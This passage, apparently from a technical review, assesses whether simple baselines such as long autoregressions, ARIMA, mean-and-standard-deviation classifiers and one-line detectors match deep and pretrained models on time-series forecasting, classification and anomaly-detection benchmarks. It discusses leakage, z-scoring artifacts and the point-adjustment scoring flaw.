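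The longer window is not an unfair advantage in every sense. It adds almost no computation to an autoregression, and researchers can give a network more history too. Zeng and colleagues also tried longer windows on the transformers of the time and found that their errors stayed flat or rose while the linear models improved, so the linear models made better use of the data than those early transformers did. We can't tell from the table whether the same is true for PatchTST and its successors, because the simple model had more history to work with. The table does show that a model with 513 coefficients is a strong baseline on this data, and there is no good reason to recommend a network that can't beat it for series like these.

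Autoregression also does better than the original DLinear, with the widest gap on ETTh2 at horizon 720 (0.395 against 0.605). Both models use long input windows, so window length probably explains little of the gap, but the number of weights might. ETTh1 and ETTh2 each have only about 8,000 training windows, so a model with 484,000 weights can easily learn noise. Autoregression feeds its forecasts back in for 720 steps and still does well, which is also a problem for the idea that one-pass forecasting was the key to the transformers' gains.

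### The reply from newer networks

PatchTST is a transformer that applies attention to short patches of a series instead of single time steps. It cuts the input window into overlapping patches of 16 steps, so a 512-step window becomes 64 patches. Each patch keeps the order of its values, which partly answers the objection that attention ignores order. Using patches also reduces the computation needed for a long window. Like the linear models, PatchTST processes each channel separately with shared weights.

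The best evidence for newer networks comes from larger datasets and from comparisons that use DLinear's stronger results. *TimeMixer* (2024), the paper on the predecessor of TimeMixer++, includes one such comparison. On the weather data, TimeMixer's average MSE over the four horizons is 0.222, about 10% lower than DLinear's 0.246. On the electricity data, the MSEs for TimeMixer, PatchTST and DLinear are 0.140, 0.147 and 0.153 at horizon 192, and 0.161, 0.163 and 0.169 at horizon 336. The DLinear errors on the electricity data match those in its original paper, which used a long input window, so a short window for DLinear does not explain the networks' lower errors there.

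PatchTST's average MSE on the weather data, 0.241, is only slightly better than DLinear's, but one of the values in that average is suspicious. At horizon 336, PatchTST's MSE is 0.306, well above DLinear's 0.265, while its MAE is lower, 0.282 against 0.319. The 0.306 is probably a copying error, and correcting it would put PatchTST further ahead.

The networks may do better here because they have more training data. The weather dataset has 21 channels and the electricity dataset has 321, while ETTh1 has seven. Counting every channel, the electricity data provide about 5.7 million training windows, roughly a hundred times as many as ETTh1. The windows overlap heavily, so the difference in usable information is smaller, but a large model can still learn non-linear patterns from the electricity data that it could not learn reliably from ETTh1. This fits the M5 results, where models trained across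 thousands of series did best.

The simple methods have stayed close to deep networks on average, though. Xu and colleagues averaged root mean squared error over seven datasets, including weather, electricity and traffic. Their tuned autoregression averaged 0.551 and DLinear averaged 0.567. The best open pretrained model they tested averaged 0.538, about 2% lower than autoregression's error.

Newer linear models have also caught up with newer networks. *vLinear*, a linear forecaster published in January 2026, has an average MAE of 0.378 on ETTm1, the same as TimeMixer++ and lower than PatchTST (0.400), DLinear (0.407) and iTransformer (0.410). The DLinear figure is again the weaker, short-window one. In Xu and colleagues' results, the tuned autoregression with the longer window has an average MAE of 0.377 on the same dataset, about level with vLinear and TimeMixer++.

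## Pretrained forecasting models against classical methods

The autoregression and the networks in the last section learned their weights from the dataset they forecast. A pretrained forecasting model learns its weights beforehand from other data, then forecasts the user's series zero-shot, meaning without any training on it.

### How a pretrained model forecasts a new series

Google Research released TimesFM-3, a transformer with about 330 million weights, on 31 August 2026. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) describes how it produces a forecast. The program first rescales the history and removes any strong straight-line trend, so a power grid's load and a corner shop's sales reach the network on a similar scale. It then cuts the history into patches of 32 values and converts each patch into a vector, so 512 hours of history become 16 vectors. These pass through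 20 transformer layers, the network outputs the forecast in blocks of 64 steps, and the program reverses the rescaling.

For each future step, the model outputs the 10th, 20th, and so on up to the 90th percentile of its predicted distribution. The 50th percentile, the median, is the point forecast.

Training consists of hiding patches in known series and adjusting the weights so that the network fills the gaps more accurately. Google used more than a trillion time points for this, drawn from a public collection of series, Wikipedia page views, Google search trends and computer-generated series.

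After pretraining, the weights stay fixed, so the model can learn about a new series only from the history in its input. A linear layer that has learned from hourly data to rely on the value 24 steps back will do so in every series. Attention calculates the importance of each patch from the patches themselves, so the same network can follow a daily cycle in one series and a weekly cycle in the next.

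Amazon's Chronos-2, from October 2025, is smaller, with 120 million weights. It can also use covariates, which are other variables that may help the forecast, such as prices or temperature. Pablo Guerron, one of its developers, calls the mechanism group attention in a conference abstract. Some layers combine information along a single series, and others combine it across a group of series the user has put together, such as ice-cream sales, temperature and planned discounts. *Forecasting Multiple Time Series*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the model predicts only the future values the user hasn't filled in, so the user can enter next week's discounts as known values. TimesFM-3 also alternates the two kinds of attention, according to *t0* (2026), a paper on a competing model.

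### What the developers claim

Both companies claim first place, but mostly over other pretrained models. Guerron's abstract claims state-of-the-art results on three benchmarks, including *fev-bench* and GIFT-Eval, and the DeepLearning.AI article puts the number of competing zero-shot models at 14. Google Research's announcement, *TimesFM-3*, claims that the model significantly outperforms other forecasting models on major benchmarks. According to DataNorth's *Google releases TimesFM-3*, this means first place among pretrained models on GIFT-Eval, *fev-bench* and a newer benchmark called TIME, ahead of rivals including Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and Datadog's Toto 2.0. A model can rank first among pretrained models even if ARIMA does nearly as well, so these claims don't settle the comparison with classical methods.

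The lead on GIFT-Eval also changes quickly. Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024) built this benchmark from 23 datasets with 144,000 series. By late April 2026, IBM Research claimed the top of its leaderboard with two models, one for point forecasts and one for percentiles, and Google claimed it four months later. Covariates play little role in GIFT-Eval, as *t0* points out, so a high rank is mainly evidence that a model can forecast a series well from its own past values.

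### Scores against statistical methods

*fev-bench* has the most useful published comparison, because it includes classical methods next to the pretrained ones. Its 21 models face 100 tasks, including electricity load, shop sales, cloud servers and hospital admissions. The main score covers percentile forecasts. For a percentile level $q$, a forecast $\hat y$ and an actual value $y$, the loss is

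$$\rho_q = 2\max\{q(y-\hat y),\ (1-q)(\hat y-y)\}.$$

With $q=0.9$, the loss is 18 when the actual value is 10 above the forecast but only 2 when it is 10 below, because a 90th percentile should lie above most outcomes. A second score uses MASE on point forecasts. Both skill scores are relative to the seasonal naive forecast.

| Method | Skill, percentile forecasts | Average win rate, percentile forecasts | Skill, point forecasts | Median seconds per 100 series |
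|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 47.3% | 91.4% | 35.5% | 0.8 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 42.2% | 79.6% | 30.2% | 1.9 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 23.0% | 34.4% | 23.7% | 29.5 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 21.3% | 41.4% | 11.6% | 20.1 |
| Statistical ensemble | 20.7% | 45.5% | 16.4% | 146.9 |
| Theta | 5.5% | 27.9% | 11.0% | 3.3 |
| Seasonal naive | 0% | 19.6% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | −26.8% | 33.0% | 2.3% | 3.5 |

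The ensemble combines several statistical models. Theta, a variant of exponential smoothing, won the M3 competition. The win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins against the other 20, so it depends on which models are included. The skill score is a better measure of how much a user gains.

Chronos-2's point forecast error is 64.5% of the seasonal naive forecast's, and the statistical ensemble's is 83.6%. Chronos-2's error is therefore about 23% lower than the ensemble's and, by the same calculation, 27% lower than automatic ARIMA's. On percentile forecasts, its error is 34% lower than the ensemble's. The gap is wider there probably in part because the statistical methods estimate uncertainty poorly. Exponential smoothing, for example, has slightly better point forecasts than the seasonal naive method but much worse percentile forecasts.

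Covariates explain only a little of the lead. On the 42 tasks with covariates that change over time, Chronos-2 had a skill score of 47.0% with the covariates and 40.9% without them.

Amazon researchers built both *fev-bench* and Chronos-2, so a similar ranking from a separate, mostly academic team is a useful check. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) built the TIME benchmark from 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used, and ran 12 pretrained models on its 98 tasks. Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and TiRex, a small recurrent model, ranked highest, and newer versions consistently beat their predecessors. On series with weak seasonality, most models had roughly 70% of the seasonal naive forecast's error. The gap between the strongest models and the others was wider on strongly seasonal series, and some older models were barely better than the seasonal naive where the cycle was stable.

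The seasonal naive forecast is the only classical method in TIME's main results, so they don't show how much of the gain an ARIMA model would also have made. Qiao and colleagues also warn that on erratic series the models often produced a nearly flat line, which can have a competitive MASE without capturing any of the movement.

### Were the statistical baselines strong enough?

In *LLMs and Foundational Models*, Bergmeir (2024) made the best-known case against the early claims for pretrained forecasting models. According to Hyndman's summary, the papers often left out statistical methods, chose them selectively or ran them badly, for example as single models instead of averages, and the pretrained models' results were often far less impressive than claimed.

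Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in their survey of this literature. Most of the pretrained forecasters they considered had been fully compared with only one linear model, DLinear. They report that their own simple autoregression matched or outperformed every open pretrained forecaster on a standard set of tasks. They used a statistical test to decide whether to difference the series and an information criterion to choose how many past values to include, then fitted the model in the ordinary way. They concluded that time-series forecasting had not yet had its "BERT moment", a reference to the 2018 language model that made pretraining the default for text.

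A related problem affected forecasters built on language models. Their developers adapted a model trained on text to numbers and credited the text training for its accuracy. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) ran ablations that replaced the language model with an attention layer that started from random weights and was trained only on the series. According to Xu and colleagues' summary, the language-model versions often did worse. The leading forecasters have since moved away from language models. None of the nine pretrained models in *fev-bench* is built on one, and Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3 learned from numerical series, so the result of Tan and colleagues doesn't apply to them.

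The criticism applies in part to *fev-bench*, though less than to the 2024 papers. The benchmark includes a statistical ensemble, gradient-boosted trees and three neural networks trained on each task. However, it caps the statistical models' history at 1,000 steps and their season length at 200, so they can't use the daily cycle in five-minute data, where a day has 288 steps. Only 13 of the 96 datasets have one-minute or five-minute data, which is too few to explain a 23% gap. A bigger omission is that *fev-bench* has no long autoregression like the one Xu and colleagues tuned, so its leaderboard doesn't show how much of Chronos-2's lead would remain against that baseline.

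### Leakage through the training data

A fair zero-shot test requires series that the model has never seen. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the data behind 22 published models. Only about 24 of 401 datasets (6%) had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any model.

The other 94% of the datasets can still be useful for testing particular models. A dataset that one team used for training can't be used to compare all 22 models fairly, but the remaining models may not have been trained on it. The Australian electricity demand dataset, for example, was training data for Lag-Llama and Timer and a zero-shot test for Chronos and TimesFM. Comparing all four models on it would confuse memorization with forecasting skill.

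Overlaps are also hard to spot. The same electricity data appear under at least three names, and one popular collection contains a second copy of the Australian series divided by 1,000. Some repositories use the same name for different data.

Meyer and colleagues describe a second, indirect form of leakage, in which a model that has never seen the test series may have trained on related series from the same period. They cite an experiment on Madrid's public transport in which researchers withheld the metro's passenger numbers and trained on data from buses, trains and roads. The MAE on the metro was 248 when the training data extended into the metro's test period and 439 when it stopped before. The error was lower because the other series shared the metro's rises and falls during that period.

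Almost every training series in that experiment was closely related to the target, so Meyer and colleagues tried a harder case. They trained a small transformer on 484 series, only seven of which were stock indices, and used it to forecast the American S&P 500 index through the 2020 crash. One version was trained on the seven indices only up to December 2019, and the other on the same indices to the end of 2020. Up to the start of May, the second version had an MAE of about 190, against 217 for the first, and it was better in eight of ten runs. After that, the two were level. A 12% gain from seven series suggests that large collections could leak a good deal of information about the test period, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody has measured the effect in full-size models.

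One proposal is that every test observation should come after the latest training date of any model in the comparison. *fev-bench* instead relies on developers to declare any overlap between their training data and its tasks. Where there is overlap, it replaces the model's score with that of Chronos-Bolt, an older model with no declared overlap. Chronos-2 also had none, while TimesFM-2.5 had declared overlap on 10% of the tasks. Removing the ten affected tasks, along with Moirai-2.0, which overlapped on too many tasks to drop them all, did not change the ranking of the remaining models. But this check covers only direct overlap, since *fev-bench* has no rule against training on related series from the same dates as the test data.

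### Tests on data the models could not have seen

Testing on companies' private records avoids the direct form of leakage, in which the test series were part of the pretraining data. *QuitoBench* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,290 test series of traffic records from the payment platform Alipay. The average MAE was 0.314 for Chronos-2, 0.319 for TimesFM-2.5 and 0.322 for TiRex, less than half that of the seasonal naive forecast (0.675) or exponential smoothing (0.695). DLinear was much closer, at 0.369, and CrossFormer, a transformer with about a million weights trained on the Alipay data, had the lowest error, 0.279. The networks trained on the Alipay data did best when the input was 96 steps long, but the pretrained models overtook them at 576 steps and above.

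The test period, the summer of 2023, overlaps with the documented training period of TimesFM-2.5, so some indirect leakage is possible. However, it seems unlikely that training on Wikipedia page views could halve the error on Alipay's server traffic through leakage.

Earlier models did much worse on similar data. *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data* (2025), a Minimize Regret blog post, describes a study by Toner and colleagues of demand in Huawei's data centres. The seasonal naive forecast beat Chronos, TimesFM and the other pretrained models on every dataset and at every horizon, often by a wide margin. The difference from the Alipay results is consistent with the progress between model generations in TIME, though the two companies' data may also differ.

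Generating new series also rules out copies of the test data in a model's training data. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated 7,200 series from nine known processes, with histories of 24 to 200 values, and forecast the next 12 steps. TimesFM-3 had the lowest average error in 16 of the 36 combinations of process and length, and a classical method did best in the other 20. TimesFM-3 was rarely far behind. Its error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method, while automatic ARIMA's reached 2.22 times and exponential smoothing's reached 3.50 times.

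The worst classical failures came from monthly-style data with only two years of history. On series generated by an exponential smoothing process, automatic exponential smoothing had a MASE of 3.03, compared with 1.14 for the seasonal naive and 1.15 for TimesFM-3. The program could choose from the right family of models, but it picked a non-seasonal one every time because two cycles were too few to estimate the seasonal pattern. An analyst who looked at the chart would have avoided this by using the seasonal naive. With four or more cycles of seasonal ARIMA data, automatic ARIMA had 21–24% less error than TimesFM-3.

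Two other results show the limits of the pretrained models. On sporadic sales, where about 70% of the values are zero, TimesFM-3 beat the general classical methods on MASE, but always forecasting zero beat TimesFM-3. Forecasting the median minimizes expected MASE, and the median here is close to zero, so a shop that followed either forecast would keep running out of stock. In a longer, 48-step test, one process grew and then levelled off near 200, but TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by the end. Its MASE was 8.37, against 1.11 for repeating the last value, and Chronos-2 made the same kind of error.

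Ebrahim and colleagues also forecast 101 US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after the documented end of TimesFM-3's training data. Automatic ARIMA had a MASE of 0.540, an average of three classical methods had 0.556, and TimesFM-3 had 0.607, but these differences were not statistically significant. This is the cleanest test on real data, and the pretrained model showed no advantage.

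The result is compatible with the large gains in *fev-bench*. Monthly economic series are mostly a trend and some noise, which ARIMA handles well. Many *fev-bench* series are hourly or finer and have both daily and weekly cycles. The standard statistical methods can model only one cycle, while a pretrained model with a long input can use several at once. The Alipay series are also recorded every hour or every ten minutes.

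### Simple patterns and leading indicators

*Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether pretrained models can forecast simple series well. It runs Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto, without further training, on SimpleTimeBench, a set of 28 artificial processes that includes straight lines, sine waves, exponential growth and random walks.

Chronos-2 was the most reliable of the three models and forecast many of the patterns well, but all three models' forecasts tended to err towards the historical average. On trends and periodic signals, forecasts erred in that direction 69% of the time for Chronos-2 and 80% for Moirai, where 50% would mean no bias. The models also underestimated exponential growth. Further training on exponential series alone improved several of Chronos-2's scores on those series by more than 50%, so the architecture can represent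 such growth. Training on all the processes together helped only a little, because improving forecasts of some patterns made forecasts of others worse.

The most striking failure involved leading indicators, variables that move before the target does. Ghoroghchian and colleagues gave the models a covariate that was an exact copy of the target, shifted ahead in time so that it already contained the correct forecast. On random walks, adding this covariate reduced Chronos-2's error only from 1.02 to 0.98 times that of the last-value forecast. A model that had used the copy would have had almost no error.

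They then repeated the test with real water levels from two sites on the Delaware River, about 100 miles apart, where upstream changes reach the downstream site roughly 14 hours later. The baseline was a DLinear model with 840 weights that trained in a few minutes on an ordinary processor.

| MASE | Chronos-2 | DLinear |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream gauge only | 7.16 | 8.82 |
| With the upstream gauge | 6.74 | 6.69 |

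Chronos-2 forecast clearly better than DLinear when both used only the river's own past, but adding data from the upstream gauge improved DLinear four times as much, and it caught up. In a more artificial test, Ghoroghchian and colleagues supplied the future price of Nvidia shares as a covariate, which reduced DLinear's error by 62% and Chronos-2's by 6%.

Chronos-2 gained from covariates in *fev-bench*, but many of those were variables like holidays and planned promotions, where the model needs only the value for the same day. With a leading indicator, the model has to work out the delay, which a small model trained on the series in question can learn directly. Pretrained models also do worse with new kinds of covariate values. *CovNovBench* (2026) tested six of them in situations such as a policy that starts or switches, and their errors were higher than under familiar conditions in 52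 of 54 comparisons.

### Financial markets

In August 2026 the US Office of Financial Research published *An Open Benchmark for Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Methods across Financial Markets*, which applies the same cleaning rules to data on shares, bonds, currencies, commodities and banks. It tests about a dozen methods, including ARIMA, Theta, NLinear and the neural network N-BEATS, that forecast each series from its own past. Asset returns were nearly unforecastable for every family of methods, but machine-learning and hybrid methods had an advantage on indicators of banks' condition and on basis spreads, which are the small price gaps between closely linked assets such as a Treasury bond and its futures contract.

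The finding about returns fits the random-walk behaviour of prices. If a pretrained model beat the last-value forecast on share prices by a wide margin, leakage would be a more likely explanation than skill. The results for spreads and bank indicators show that a single verdict for "financial data" would be wrong.

### Convenience as the gain

Hyndman sees no general improvement in accuracy from pretrained models yet. But they spare an organisation from choosing and fitting a model for each dataset, which matters most to teams with no statistician. On this view, a pretrained model that is only as accurate as ARIMA can still be worth using.

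Pretrained models can be faster and easier to use than classical methods. In *fev-bench*, Chronos-2 took 0.8 seconds per 100 series, compared with 20 seconds for automatic ARIMA and 147 for the statistical ensemble, but only Chronos-2 ran on a graphics processor. The ensemble exceeded a six-hour limit on four tasks. Automatic ARIMA chooses a model for the user, but the user must still supply the season length, and the method can fail badly on a short history.

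Anyone who uses a model without checking it needs one that rarely fails badly, and only some pretrained models qualify. In simulations by Ebrahim and colleagues, Chronos-2's worst-case error was 2.75 times the best method's and Chronos-Bolt's was 3.06 times, both worse than automatic ARIMA's 2.22. TimesFM-3 was the exception, but its licence forbids commercial use of the downloadable weights.

Hyndman adds that leaderboards seldom include running costs, and that the forecasts are hard to explain. He recommends a rolling-origin test on the organisation's own data instead of a public ranking. Such a test is especially important because, as *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* argues, a model's zero-shot accuracy depends heavily on the fields its training data came from. For a company with thousands of hourly series, Chronos-2 is a sensible first model to test,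 given its published scores. For a few monthly series with ten years of history, ARIMA is likely to be as accurate, and it runs on a laptop.

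## What very simple methods achieve in classification and anomaly detection

Unlike ARIMA, exponential smoothing and long autoregressions, several simple baselines for classification and anomaly detection ignore the order of the values. On some standard datasets, they still match or beat methods designed for time series. This is often because of how the data were collected, labelled or scored.

### Two numbers per series

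Henderson and colleagues ran a classifier that uses only the mean and standard deviation of each series on all 128 problems in the UCR archive. For each problem, they compared 30 accuracies with the chance level, one from the archive's own train-test split and 29 from resamples.

The classifier beat chance on 69 problems (54%), often by a wide margin, and on two of them it labelled every test series correctly. Researchers use these problems to compare methods for recognising shapes and rhythms, but in about half of them some of the class information seems unrelated to shape or rhythm. A few of the 69 results may be weaker evidence than they appear, because a classifier can score well on plain accuracy by always choosing the most common class.

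To see how much the order of the values matters, Henderson and colleagues added catch22, a set of 22 features chosen from a library of thousands. The features measure properties including periodic patterns, the spacing of outliers and the correlation of a series with its own past, and none depends on the mean or standard deviation. Accuracy rose by an average of 33.7 percentage points across the 124 problems where the features could be calculated, though the difference was not statistically significant on 45 of them.

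Many of the datasets came with every series already rescaled to the same mean and spread, so almost any useful feature would bring a large gain, which pushes the average up. Order probably also matters on some of the 45, because a small dataset can hide a real difference.

### The gun-pose dataset and z-scoring

One of the two perfect scores came from the gun-pose dataset with an "old" and a "young" class. Dau and colleagues filmed the same man and woman in 2003 and again in 2018. The 2003 footage is the "young" class and the 2018 footage is the "old" class. Henderson and colleagues attributed the score to the younger actor being shorter, with a shorter arm, but that doesn't fit the data, because both actors appear in each class.

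So the classifier was telling two recording sessions apart. The series records the hand's horizontal position in the picture, and its mean and spread depend on where the camera stood and how much of the scene it covered. Dau and colleagues tried to reproduce the original set-up, and they list ageing, equipment and processing as the differences that might remain. Equipment and processing are the more likely causes of a shift in level that separates the classes perfectly. If a complex model also scores 100% here, that is no evidence that it can recognise age, or even movement. Henderson and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis in which tilting the camera by about 1.9 degrees made accuracy collapse.

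Z-scoring, the rescaling to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 mentioned earlier, removes this kind of signal. It subtracts a series' own mean $\bar x$ from each value and divides by the series' own standard deviation $s$:

$$z_t = \frac{x_t - \bar x}{s}.$$

Z-scoring turns both the series 10, 12, 14 and the series 100, 120, 140 into −1.22, 0, 1.22. Dau and colleagues point out that if the woman wore high heels at a second filming session, or the camera zoomed in, this would change the raw values but not the z-scored ones.

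Normalizing a series removes its level and spread, which sometimes carry real information. The other perfect score came from recordings of feeding insects, where each class has its own average voltage in a circuit connecting the insect to its food. The differences could come from biology or from the wiring. In a set of brain recordings that Henderson and colleagues describe, the standard deviation alone completely separates epileptic activity from that of people resting with their eyes open, a task on which others had used wavelet transforms and multi-layer neural networks. Seizures produce large voltage swings, so a doctor would want to keep that information. Dau and colleagues think such cases are very rare. Where they occur, it is better to leave the data raw, run the two-number classifier, and credit a complex method only with its improvement over that classifier.

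The archive's datasets are not consistently z-scored. Dau and colleagues describe the older ones as z-scored, but supplied raw values where they could for the 43 they added in 2018, which include both datasets with perfect scores. The two-number classifier beat chance on 69 datasets, so at least 26 of these must be older ones that were supposedly z-scored. Unequal class sizes may account for some of those successes and faulty rescaling for others. In ECG200, a heartbeat dataset, the sum of the squared values separates the two classes perfectly. That sum is the same for all correctly z-scored series of equal length, so the difference must come from a mistake in preparing the data.

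### When extra features lower accuracy

Henderson and colleagues also tested the mean and standard deviation alone on the schizophrenia brain scans mentioned earlier. Each scan gives 82 series, one per brain region, so these two features make 164 inputs per person. Adding the catch22 features raises that to 1,968. In ten repeats of ten-fold cross-validation, with the same folds for both models, balanced accuracy was 67.5% with the two features per region and 63.6% with all 24, a significant drop.

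The timing of brain activity may still be informative about schizophrenia. With 166 people and 1,968 inputs, a linear model has far more weights than examples, and the researchers fixed the strength of the penalty on large weights instead of tuning it. A tuned penalty might have closed the gap. The baseline's 67.5% may also be confounded, since the patients were on average five years older than the healthy group and only 25% of them were women, compared with 47% of the healthy group. Still, 67.5% is well within the range a meta-analysis found for published classifiers on this kind of scan. If a deep network gets a similar score and its developers compare it only with the 50% chance level, they haven't shown that it uses the dynamics at all.

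### Six feature sets and three baselines

In *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks*, Henderson and Fulcher (August 2026) tested how well the simple approach works without level and spread, which they removed by z-scoring every series in 124 UCR problems. They compared six public feature libraries, from catch22 with 22 features to tsfresh with 783. For each library, they trained a linear classifier on the features, with a penalty to limit overfitting.

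They added three baselines. The first uses 101 quantiles: the minimum, the maximum and the 99 percentiles between them. Quantiles describe the distribution of values in more detail than a mean and standard deviation, but they also ignore the order of the values. The second uses 200 Fourier coefficients, which give the strength and timing of the 100 slowest waves in the series, counting the constant term as one. The third combines the two.

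To put easy and hard problems on one scale, they defined a normalized performance score for feature set $j$ on problem $i$:

$$\text{NPS}_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij} - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the set's mean accuracy over 30 resamples, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the accuracies the six libraries obtained on that problem. If the six average 80% with a standard deviation of 4 points, a set with 86% scores 1.5, whereas an average rank would show only that it came first. But where all six libraries get about 99% and barely vary, a gain of half a point can also score above 1, so one needs the raw accuracies as well.

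The 101 quantiles beat all six libraries on PigArtPressure, where they scored 2.92, and on OliveOil, EthanolLevel and Meat. The Fourier coefficients scored above 1 on ChlorineConcentration, Beef, Meat and ECGFiveDays, which means only that they beat the average library, not necessarily the best. On Beef they reached 72.0%, against 77.9% for tsfresh. The combined set scored above 1 on nine problems.

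Several of these datasets are odd choices for testing time-series methods. OliveOil, EthanolLevel, Meat and Beef contain spectra, in which position represents wavelength, not time. In PigArtPressure, each of the 52 classes is an individual pig, with only two training recordings per pig and no common starting point in the heartbeat. A pig's distribution of blood pressures may help identify it, while methods that depend on alignment struggle. The result on EthanolLevel, the alcohol dataset, is also doubtful. Its original split kept each type of bottle on one side, but Henderson and Fulcher re-drew the splits at random, as they did for every problem, so the quantiles may partly reflect differences between bottles.

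Across the whole archive, the baselines mostly did worse than the six libraries. The libraries had 82.9% of their scores between −1 and 1. Including the three baselines lowers that share to 68.5%, so only about 40% of the baselines' scores were in that range. Since a baseline scored above 1 on just 11 problems, more than half of the baseline scores must have been below −1. After z-scoring, these baselines are therefore a useful check on particular datasets but not a general substitute for richer features.

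The libraries were hard to tell apart in performance. Henderson and Fulcher compared them in pairs on each problem, using a t-test corrected for overlapping training sets, and report that 85.3% of the comparisons ended in a tie. That figure is inconsistent with their reported win rates. The three best libraries won 29%, 18% and 18% of their comparisons, and each library takes part in a third of all comparisons, so at least 22% had a winner and at most 78% were ties. Even 78% would be a large majority, given that the libraries differ 35-fold in size.

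When a library did stand out, the reason was often a type of feature that it lacked or that the others lacked. Kats, a library from Facebook, got 65.7% on SyntheticControl when the others averaged 98.1%, because it has no feature for the slope of a trend. On Beef, tsfresh led the other libraries by 26 points. Removing its 400 Fourier features lowered its score by 9.7 points, so they account for a little over a third of the lead.

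Neither of the two studies tested the field's strongest classifiers, such as HIVE-COTE (a large ensemble of different kinds of classifier) or ROCKET and its successors. No classifier can do better on the two problems where the mean and standard deviation reach 100%. Dau and colleagues list 12 datasets on which some method had already reached 100% by 2018, including Meat and ECGFiveDays, so the baselines cannot beat the best classifiers on either. On most of the other problems, the strongest classifiers very probably beat quantiles and Fourier coefficients comfortably, since ordinary feature libraries already do. These studies can't show how large the gap is on each problem.

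### Point adjustment and the random detector

Anomaly detection has an extra difficulty, which is that researchers long used a scoring rule under which random numbers could win.

A detector gives each time step an anomaly score and flags the steps whose score exceeds a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged steps that really are anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous steps that the detector flags. The F1 score combines them:

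$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Many papers apply a rule called point adjustment before they calculate F1. If the detector flags at least one step inside an anomalous segment, the whole segment counts as detected. The rationale is that an operator needs only one alarm during a fault to go and look at the machine. But the rule gives hits more weight than false alarms, since one lucky flag in a fault lasting 1,000 steps counts as 1,000 correct steps, while a false alarm at one step counts as a single error.

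Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, worked out what this does for a detector that ignores the data. Suppose that a share $\gamma$ of all steps is anomalous, in segments of $n$ steps. The detector draws each score at random between 0 and 1 and flags the step if the score is above $\delta$. It misses a whole segment only if all $n$ scores fall below the threshold, which has probability $\delta^n$. After point adjustment, approximately,

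$$\text{recall} = 1-\delta^n, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\gamma(1-\delta^n)}{\gamma(1-\delta^n) + (1-\gamma)(1-\delta)}.$$

A detector that flags steps at random can get a high F1 score under point adjustment, which counts a whole anomalous segment as detected if any step in it is flagged. If 5% of steps are anomalous, in segments of 1,000 steps, and the threshold is 0.995, the detector flags one step in 200. Recall is 99%, because a segment that long almost always contains a flag, and precision is 91%, because so few normal steps are flagged. The F1 score is 0.95, compared with about 0.01 for the same flags without the adjustment. With segments of only 90 steps, the random detector's F1 is about 0.76 at the best threshold, so the adjustment inflates scores most on datasets with long anomalies.

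Kim and colleagues then compared random scores with seven published neural networks on the five most popular datasets. SWaT and WADI come from small-scale water plants, MSL and SMAP from NASA spacecraft, and SMD from 28 computer servers. They also tried a baseline whose anomaly score is the norm of the vector of sensor readings over a window of 120 steps.

| Dataset | Best network, adjusted F1 | Random scores, adjusted F1 | Best network, plain F1 | Random scores, plain F1 | Input size, plain F1 |
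|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 0.935 | **0.969** | **0.810** | 0.216 | 0.781 |
| WADI | 0.855 | **0.965** | **0.570** | 0.109 | 0.353 |
| MSL | 0.927 | **0.931** | 0.217 | 0.190 | **0.239** |
| SMAP | 0.942 | **0.961** | **0.333** | 0.227 | 0.229 |
| SMD | **0.944** | 0.804 | **0.529** | 0.080 | 0.494 |

With point adjustment, random anomaly scores rank first on four of the five datasets. The exception is SMD, where anomalies last only 90 steps on average. Without the adjustment, the random scores drop to the bottom. The networks' unadjusted scores on MSL and SMAP are surprisingly low. On MSL, flagging every step gives an F1 of 0.19, and the best of the seven networks gets 0.217. Papers that reported only the adjusted F1 of around 0.9 made these datasets look nearly solved.

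The input-size baseline involves no learning. It works because many of the anomalies are sudden spikes. An untrained network does nearly as well because its small random weights keep its output close to zero, so the gap between input and output is roughly the input. GDN, a network that learns which sensors influence each other, beat both baselines on four of the five datasets. Most of the other networks didn't, although Kim and colleagues used the best figures from each network's own paper where these existed. The table shows only the best network for each dataset, which also favors the networks.

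Their proposed fix adjusts a segment only if the detector has flagged more than $K$ percent of it, and averages the F1 score over all values of $K$ from 0 to 100. On SWaT, a trained network then gets 0.88 and random anomaly scores get 0.41. All these F1 scores, including plain F1, are also flawed because they use whichever threshold gives the best result on the test labels, which the operators of a water plant would not have.

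### Detectors in one line of code

Even a sound score says little if the anomalies are obvious. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, called a problem trivial if one line of MATLAB using only basic operations, such as means, maxima and differences, could solve it. Their general line for the Yahoo benchmark flags a step when the change from the previous value is unusually large for its surroundings:

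$$|x_t - x_{t-1}| > u\,m_t + c\,s_t + b,$$

where $m_t$ and $s_t$ are the moving average and moving standard deviation of those changes, $u$ is 0 or 1, and $c$ and $b$ are constants. A variant leaves out the absolute value. One or other version solved 316 of the 367 series (86%). For 193 of them a fixed cut-off $b$ was enough, with no moving average at all.

These one-liners could not be deployed as detectors, because Wu and Keogh used the labels to choose the constants separately for each series. The 86% is therefore not comparable with the accuracy of a method that has to choose its settings in advance. The results do show that easy solutions exist, so a good score on this data is not evidence that a deep network was needed. The one-liners solved 66% of the real Yahoo series, compared with 91% of the series in the benchmark's other three groups combined.

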